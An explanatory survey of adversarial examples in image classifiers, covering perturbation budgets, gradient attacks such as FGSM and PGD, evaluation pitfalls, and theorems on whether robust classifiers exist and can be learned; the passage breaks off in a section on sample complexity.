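# Removing simple adversarial examples from machine learning models: what is achievable and what is not

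## What adversarial examples are and what counts as a simple one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer, although the right answer has not changed. For example, an image-recognition program may correctly label a photograph of a bus, then label it "ostrich" after an attacker changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known about the effect in deep neural networks since 2013 and have not eliminated it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report on an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test images, but 0% when an attacker can adjust each image slightly.

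Most of the proposed remedies change either the training or the architecture, meaning the arrangement of a model's layers and connections. Whether they can work depends a good deal on which adversarial examples they are meant to remove and what counts as removing them. Even "simple" has several meanings here, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

### Inputs, distances and budgets

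A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input is a row of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score.

Most of the research uses two collections of labelled photographs. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, each photograph is 150,528 numbers. Early papers also rely on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits.

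The perturbation, written $\delta$, is what the attacker adds to the original input $x$, so the model receives $x+\delta$. Two common measures of its size are the ℓ∞ distance and the ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one number in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line length of $\delta$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Both limits allow small changes to every pixel, but an ℓ2 limit also allows large changes to a few pixels.

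The largest perturbation the attacker may use is the budget, $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack, uses the conventional values: an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Computers store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different perturbations. Moving all 3,072 numbers in an image by eight steps, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, while the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would let an attacker move only about 254 of them that far.

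A budget makes sense only if the right answer stays the same everywhere inside it, and this condition is easy to break. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label, so the reported accuracy showed only that the test used a weak attack.

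Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker alters each input within the budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. In practice, researchers estimate it by attacking the model and counting the inputs it still gets right.

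### The discovery

Spammers had been beating simple mail filters by adding innocent words since the early 2000s. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made this kind of attack systematic in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. They attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting how often each of about 100 keywords occurs. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so the attack added keywords. It chose them using the gradient, which measures how fast the detector's score changes as each count changes, and added whichever keywords made the file look less suspicious fastest. A linear detector, which adds up weighted counts, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who could not look inside the detector did nearly as well by training a stand-in on 100 files.

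Neural networks seemed much more robust in the same experiment, but this was because the search missed adversarial examples that existed. The networks' score was almost flat around most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled the file towards typical harmless ones, the search could continue, and the networks failed too.

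Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the phenomenon and showed it in deep networks for images. They searched for the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 distance, that would make a network give an image a wrong label of their choosing. For every network and image they tried, they found a perturbation that was hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with different designs or training data. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, accuracy was still 51% under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but it fell to zero under adversarial perturbations with about a sixteenth of the noise's spread.

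### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions, and that even a linear function has them if it has many inputs. People had at first suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of strange behavior between the training examples.

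The arithmetic is short. Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images whose score is the sum of 3,072 inputs, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Give the attacker the usual budget of 8/255. An attacker who knows the weights raises every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every other input by the same amount. Each input then contributes 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.0003, and all the contributions point the same way:

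$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Now let the attacker choose the signs by tossing a coin. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of what remains (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The two perturbations have the same size in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distance, but their effects differ by a factor of √3072, or about 55. If the classifier's margin for the correct label were 0.5, the aligned change would overturn it. The random change would do so only if its effect were almost thirty standard deviations from the mean. The ratio depends only on the number of inputs, and for ImageNet-sized images it is about 388.

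This also explains why training a model on random noise does so little to protect it from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on images with random noise that changed every pixel by the full budget. It still got 86.2% of their adversarial examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

It is less clear how well the linear account applies to deep networks. Many modern networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the account implies that an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above holds for linear models, and an attack based on it works against deep networks, but these measurements are strong evidence that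 linearity is not the full explanation for deep networks.

### How an attacker searches

The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the right label is $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise it.

The cheapest version takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

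$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per input number, which measures how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ moves every input number by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the aligned change worked out above, and no better attack exists within the budget. For a deep network, the method assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the slope at $x$ still holds at the edge of the budget.

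Projected gradient descent, or PGD, makes the same move many times in smaller steps and checks the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{t}$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size, which is smaller than $\varepsilon$. If a number is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or outside the range from 0 to 1, the projection $\Pi$ moves it to the nearest allowed value. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget, and a careful attacker repeats it from several such points.

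Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They made PGD the basis of adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated during training.

PGD can still fail for fairly mundane reasons, two of which Croce and Hein (2020) identified in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. First, a fixed step size may suit one model but not another. Second, the usual loss, cross-entropy, becomes almost flat when a model is extremely confident, so the computed gradient rounds to zero and the attack makes no progress. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, can restore the gradient.

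Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a ratio of score differences that stays the same however confident the model is. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

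Using several attacks can expose weaknesses that a single attack misses. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's trials had an accuracy of 89.48% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 0.00% under the score-ratio version. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

An attacker needs the model's weights to use any of the gradient formulas, a setting known as white-box. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers, sometimes with scores and sometimes just the label. That attacker can query the model repeatedly, as in Square Attack, or can train a stand-in, attack it, and hope that the result carries over. Access to the weights makes a large difference. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to attack their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 50.0%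 when they used the network's own weights, to 64.2% when they made the perturbations on a separately trained copy, and only to 86.0% when they used a copy trained only on ordinary images.

Robust accuracy means little without a threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Benchmarks generally assume the white-box case, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

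### Four senses of "simple"

The literature has no agreed definition of a simple adversarial example. The field's general vocabulary is also still changing. For example, the US standards agency NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026 on a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026). People use "simple adversarial example" in at least four senses, and it helps to distinguish them.

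The most common meaning of "simple" is that the change is small in distance, within some budget such as 8/255. This meaning is the easiest to state exactly, and nearly all the theorems and benchmarks use it. Whether 8/255 is small is debatable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at that budget are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection programs pick out nearly all of them. A program may detect changes that a person cannot see, so the objection does not show that the right label is in doubt, but it does show that a change can be small in distance and still easy to detect.

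Large changes to pixel values can also be unimportant to a person looking at the image. For example, turning a photograph by a few degrees can alter thousands of pixel values by large amounts. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be robust.

An adversarial example can also be simple in the sense that an attacker can find it with few gradient computations or queries to the model. FGSM needs one gradient. The PGD test in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) needs 500, because it takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starts. This kind of simplicity depends more on the combination of model and attack than on the altered image, since a defence may make adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer.

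Other adversarial examples are simple because they are short to describe. An ordinary perturbation requires a new list of thousands of numbers for each image, whereas a rotation requires only an angle, and a sticker requires one picture and a position. A single pattern can also work on most photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns for six ImageNet networks, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the answer on 78% to 94% of images that had not been used to build it. On one of the networks, a universal pattern changed the answer on 85% of images, while a random pattern of the same ℓ2 length did so on about 10%. The pattern built for VGG-19 also changed more than half the answers of each of the other five networks.

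In the last sense of "simple", an adversarial example is known in advance, meaning the designer has it, or the recipe for making it, in time to train on it. Defending against those particular examples is often easy, but the network can remain vulnerable to new ones of the same kind. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal patterns for one network and continued its training with those patterns mixed into the images. A new pattern computed for the retrained network still changed its answer on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. When they repeated the whole procedure, the figure was 80.0%, so the second round of training brought no further improvement.

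These meanings of "simple" overlap but are not the same. An FGSM example is small and takes little computation to find, but its description is as long as the image. A universal pattern is trivial to apply but takes a fair amount of computation to construct; the ones above required repeated passes over 10,000 images. A rotation is short to describe and easy to search for, since few angles are worth trying, but it can be very large in ℓ∞ distance. A result about small perturbations therefore doesn't directly apply to rotations, and a defence against one published pattern is little evidence of robustness to small perturbations in general.

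### Three grades of removal

"Removed", like "simple", can mean several things. In the weakest sense, the model now answers correctly on adversarial examples that were already known. In a stronger sense, no attack tried so far within the budget succeeds. In the strongest sense, there is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that have such a proof.

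A model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, because a better attack may be found later. Its proved accuracy is a lower bound, because an input without a proof may still be safe. The gap between the two is often wide, but it can be narrow. For one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the true robust accuracy lies between the proved figure of 93.32% cited by Croce and Hein and the 93.96% measured under AutoAttack.

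People have most often fooled themselves by mistaking resistance to one attack for resistance to stronger ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues first trained a network on one-step adversarial examples, its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but this was measured with the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way with a large perturbation budget overfit to the one-step examples and showed no robustness against PGD, a multi-step attack.

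The clearest demonstration comes from Wong and colleagues, who trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step examples at the standard budget of 8/255, starting each attack from the unaltered image. The network's accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD at the same budget. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tracks such a collapse during training. Around the thirteenth pass through the training data, accuracy on one-step examples suddenly jumps, on both training and test images, and accuracy under PGD suddenly drops. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes this to gradient masking, meaning that training has changed the model so that its gradient no longer points towards adversarial examples. An attack that computes the gradient only once then fails, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

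Wong and colleagues changed the training slightly by starting each one-step attack from a random point within the budget. The network then kept 44.01% accuracy under PGD, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 85.32%. Lengthening the step to 16/255 brought accuracy under PGD back to 0.00%. A designer who measured only accuracy on one-step examples would have missed the collapse, because that accuracy had just improved.

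## Theorems on whether adversarial examples must exist

The attacks described so far succeed against particular networks, which leaves open whether a better network could resist them. Since 2018 several groups have tried to settle this question with theorems that apply to every classifier, regardless of its architecture or training. Few people dispute the proofs, but it is harder to tell whether photographs satisfy their assumptions.

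### Concentration of measure

Most of these theorems rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If you paint the northern half of a sphere of radius 1 in three-dimensional space and extend the paint 0.1 past the equator, it covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same extension leaves less than one part in seven million of the surface unpainted.

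This happens because a point's squared coordinates must add up to 1, so with n coordinates, a typical one is only about 1/√n in size, or 0.018 when n is 3,072. A point's height above the equator is one of those coordinates, so nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, wherever one puts the poles. The painted region doesn't have to be a half-sphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, extending any region that covers half the sphere by a given distance adds at least as much area as the same extension of a half-sphere.

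A good classifier's errors cover far less than half the space, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that extending the error region twice can still reach nearly every point. The argument assumes that extending any region that covers at least half the space by a distance b reaches all but a share α of the space, and that the errors cover more than α. If extending the error region by b covered no more than half the space, the points outside the extended region would cover at least half. Extending those points by b would then reach all but α of the space, including some of the errors. But every point outside the extended region is farther than b from any error, so the extended region must cover more than half the space. Extending it by b again therefore reaches all but α of the space.

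This argument applies to any model, as long as the space is concentrated and the error rate is above the threshold. Spheres, bell-curve (Gaussian) data and any data whose coordinates are statistically independent are all concentrated. Mahloujifar and colleagues use an inequality that gives concrete numbers for independent coordinates. If a classifier has a 1% error rate on inputs with 3,072 independent coordinates, an attacker who can change any 169 of them (about 5.5%) can turn 99% of inputs into errors.

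*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can also find such errors efficiently when the coordinates are independent. Its attacks run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of coordinates. These adversarial examples are therefore simple in that they are both close to the original input and efficient to find. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural images are concentrated.

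*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also applies isoperimetric inequalities to networks with random weights.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) designed a task simple enough to check the geometry directly. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

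They trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after each step, so the right answer could not change. The attack found errors that were on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, measured to the nearest error, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

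Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The largest possible average distance from a random point to the nearest error is approximately

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In 500 dimensions, this limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles it. Gilmer and colleagues measured networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. In all of them, the errors were about as far from typical points as the limit allowed.

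The limit does not apply when the error rate is exactly zero. On this task, a rule that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors and withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also obtains a nearly perfect robust classifier, using the distances between data points, which are about 1.41 for random points on the inner sphere and about 1.84 for those on the outer sphere.

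Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that squared its hidden units' values, so its decision boundary was always an ellipsoid and they could tell from 500 coefficients whether any errors existed. After training on 50 million points, it had none. After training on only a million, more than half the coefficients were outside the range required for zero error, so errors existed, but 20 million test points revealed none. When they started from an error-free setting and trained for 1,000 more steps, adversarial examples appeared because training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss.

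On this task, adversarial examples result from errors too rare for ordinary testing to detect, and a suitable architecture trained on enough data can remove them.

### Data spread through a cube

Photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie inside a cube with sides of length 1, not on a sphere. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a theorem for this case. They describe each class by a probability density over the cube, and U is the highest value of that density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and U rises as the class becomes more concentrated in part of it.

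Suppose the classifier assigns at most half the cube to a class. For a random image of that class, the classifier either gets the image wrong or gives a different label to some point within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\big(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

For an evenly spread class, this is nearly 90% at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 and 99.4% at a budget of 1. Both budgets are tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is about 55.

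But the guarantee is very sensitive to U. If no pixel value in a class exceeds 0.99, the class occupies at most 0.99³⁰⁷² of the cube's volume, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, so U is more than 10¹³. At a budget of 0.5, the formula then gives a large negative number, which guarantees nothing, and the result stays negative until the budget reaches about 3. Real classes are far more concentrated than this because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

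For ℓ∞ budgets, the theorem is weak even when the data are evenly spread. For example, a classifier can use a single pixel and split the cube at 0.5. An attacker who may change every pixel by 8/255 gains nothing from changing the others, and can cross the boundary only from points within 8/255 of it. These points make up about 6% of the cube's volume. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets nearly match their ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

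The theorems also differ in what they count as an adversarial example. Shafahi and colleagues count any nearby point that the classifier labels differently, even if the correct label has changed too. If two classes overlap or touch, even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples by this definition. The theorems of Gilmer and colleagues and of Mahloujifar and colleagues count only points that the classifier gets wrong.

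Shafahi and colleagues also examined the common belief that more pixels make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical ones. Doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 distance between any two images, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the perturbation the best possible classifier can withstand. Relative to the distances between images, the extra pixels therefore don't change the robustness that is achievable. A doubled digit has 3,136 pixels, close to the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

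### Distances between real classes

On MNIST, ordinary classifiers seem to be far from the geometric limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance was 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore allow a classifier to make about as many errors at about five times the average distance.

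Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes are to each other. For every image in four collections, they found the nearest training image with a different label, by ℓ∞ distance. The collections included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

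| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Budget in their tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

They first removed a handful of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images that were duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy.

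If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is robust to every perturbation smaller than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class stays nearest. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

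This is good evidence that the classes in these collections are not too close together for robust classification. It is weaker evidence about images outside the collections, because Yang and colleagues measured finite samples, and a cat image outside those samples may be closer to a dog image. The ℓ∞ distance can also be large because of a single number, since two images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by that much.

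The classifier in the proof also can't be used in practice, because it requires the distance from an image to the whole of each class, including images nobody has collected. A new cat image may be far from every training image and closest to a dog, so choosing the class of the nearest training image would give the wrong answer. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs tasks where a robust classifier exists but no learning algorithm can reliably find it from the available data.

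### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Networks trained to be robust usually lose some clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

In their task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is reliable and equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d of them reduces the standard deviation to 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the average has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so a classifier that uses it is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

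An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy. For d = 3,072, η is about 0.054, so the required budget is about 0.11, which is small compared with the reliable feature's values of ±1. After this shift, the classifier that uses the average labels less than 1% of inputs correctly.

No other classifier can avoid the conflict. Consider inputs where the reliable feature is +1 but the weak ones have mean −η. Without an attacker, these come from class −1, on the occasions when the reliable feature is wrong. A classifier with very high clean accuracy must answer −1 on nearly all of them. But the attacker can produce inputs with exactly the same distribution from class +1, on the far more frequent occasions when the reliable feature is right, and the classifier will answer −1 there too. Working this through, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 −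 δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

The result does not apply if the attacker's budget is below 2η or if the reliable feature is always right. Yang and colleagues object that it also depends on overlapping classes. Almost any input could have come from either class, because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and bell curves extend indefinitely, whereas the image collections they measured have clear gaps between classes. The attacked inputs also may not count as adversarial examples. They statistically resemble members of the other class, and their correct label stays the same only if we assume that a person would judge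 by the reliable feature.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) connects robustness to model size. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the ℓ2 size of the input change that causes it. If a model outputs exactly +1 or −1 on its training inputs, its output cannot change sign within ℓ2 distance 1/L of any of them. A smaller L therefore means a smoother and more robust model.

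Their law concerns a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions. If the model fits them more closely than the true pattern behind the noise does, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof again uses concentration. On concentrated data a smooth function is nearly constant, so the probability that a function fixed in advance matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For one of them to match, p must be at least about nd/L².

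Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough when the training points are well separated, because the model can store every point with its label and put a smooth bump at each. The law covers essentially any architecture whose output varies smoothly with its parameters, and compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the limit.

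The figure of 154 million depends heavily on the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant d to be an effective dimension, closer to the number of ways images actually vary than to the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues estimate it at about 20 for a class of natural images. The law also requires bell-curve concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends it to data with heavier, exponential tails, but at full strength only if the model's complexity, roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. For larger models the bound weakens to about n√d/p, and Peter shows that this weakening is real for some data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumes only that the data are bounded, and the factor d disappears from the bound.

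| Assumption about the data | Parameters needed for L near 1 | CIFAR-10, constants left out |
|---|---|---:|
| Bell-curve concentration, d = 3,072 | nd | 154 million |
| Exponential concentration, d = 3,072 | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Bell-curve concentration, effective dimension 20 | 20n | 1 million |
| Any bounded data | n | 50,000 |

The choice of L matters just as much. The law assumes inputs scaled to a size of about 1, so a model with L = 1 withstands changes about as large as the inputs. Scaling the CIFAR-10 cube to a diagonal of 1 reduces the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to about 0.009. A model with L = 100 withstands changes of that size, and nd/L² is then only about 15,000, so the law may hardly constrain network size at the usual budgets.

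Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. An effective dimension d between 15 and 150 would put nd at 1 to 10 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that robustness would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion.

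A large enough model may still not be robust. Peter cites work that found random-feature models, which train only the last layer, to be non-robust at every size. The law also concerns the fit to the training data, whereas robust accuracy concerns new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently smooth model that fits its training data below the noise level must do worse under attack on new data than on the training data, because it cannot predict fresh noise. The law's conclusion does not apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise.

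### What the theorems imply for photographs

Concentration can matter even if images do not fill the cube. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that if a smooth function generates images from normally distributed variables, concentration among those variables could carry over to the images. The size of this effect would depend on the number of variables. At a 1% error rate, the formula for the spheres puts the nearest error about a tenth of a radius away with 500 variables and about half a radius away with 20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

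Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the budget and the distance measure. For every collection with more than one class, there is some budget at which no classifier can resist every attack. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance. With a budget of 0.106, or about 27/255, an attacker can turn either of them into the image halfway between, which no classifier can label correctly for both. At 8/255, the measured distances allow a classifier that labels every image in the collection correctly even under attack, and none of these theorems rules one out.

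## Theorems on whether training can find a robust model

Even when a robust classifier exists, a designer still has to find it with limited examples and computing time. Designers usually search by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps that lower the loss.

### How many more examples robustness needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the data needed for clean and for robust accuracy in a two-class data model. Each input is a list of d numbers. The average input is θ for one class and −θ for the other, and a typical entry of θ has a size of about 1. Each input equals its class average plus bell-curve noise, whose standard deviation can be up to a small constant times d^(1/4). For d = 3,072, d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so a single entry is weak evidence of the class.

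One labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. A classifier can use the entries of a positive example as weights and label new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. This works because θ contributes about d in magnitude to the sum, while the noise contributes only a small fraction of that.

These weights are easy to attack because they are mostly noise. An attacker who shifts every number by ε against the sign of its weight changes the sum by roughly ε × d × d^(1/4), which outweighs the useful part once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the number of examples needed for robustness at larger budgets is, leaving out constants,

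$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

With ε held fixed, the requirement grows with √d, which is about 55 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every algorithm has a robust accuracy close to 50%, about the same as always giving one answer. In the proof, the attacker computes the best estimate of θ from the training examples, subtracts it from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. When examples are scarce, the entries of this estimate are small enough for the change to stay within the perturbation budget, and the training data then provides no information for telling the two classes apart.

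The attacker uses one fixed pattern per class, which works against every classifier trained on those examples. The designer can compute the same pattern from the same data, but knowing it does not help. In this model, an adversarial example can be small, short to describe and known in advance, but impossible to remove without more data.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose entries are all +1 or −1. Rounding each entry to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one training example to be robust, the same number it needs for ordinary accuracy. Linear classifiers, which cannot round, still need many more. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for a robust network. On CIFAR-10, the layer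 made no significant difference.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments suggest a shortage of data. An adversarially trained network withstood PGD attacks on almost all of its training images but only 47% of test images, though its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

### Learning without assumptions about the data

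Other theorems give a number of examples that is enough whatever the data look like. They concern a class of rules, such as all the classifiers that one network architecture can represent. The VC dimension of the class, written v here, is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning with two labels, if some rule in the class makes no errors, about v/β examples are enough to find one with an error rate below β, and any rule in the class that fits the examples will do.

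The natural way to train a robust model is to choose a rule that withstands every allowed change to the training examples. Adversarial training attempts this. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this approach can fail even when the class of rules has VC dimension 1, no matter how much training data is available.

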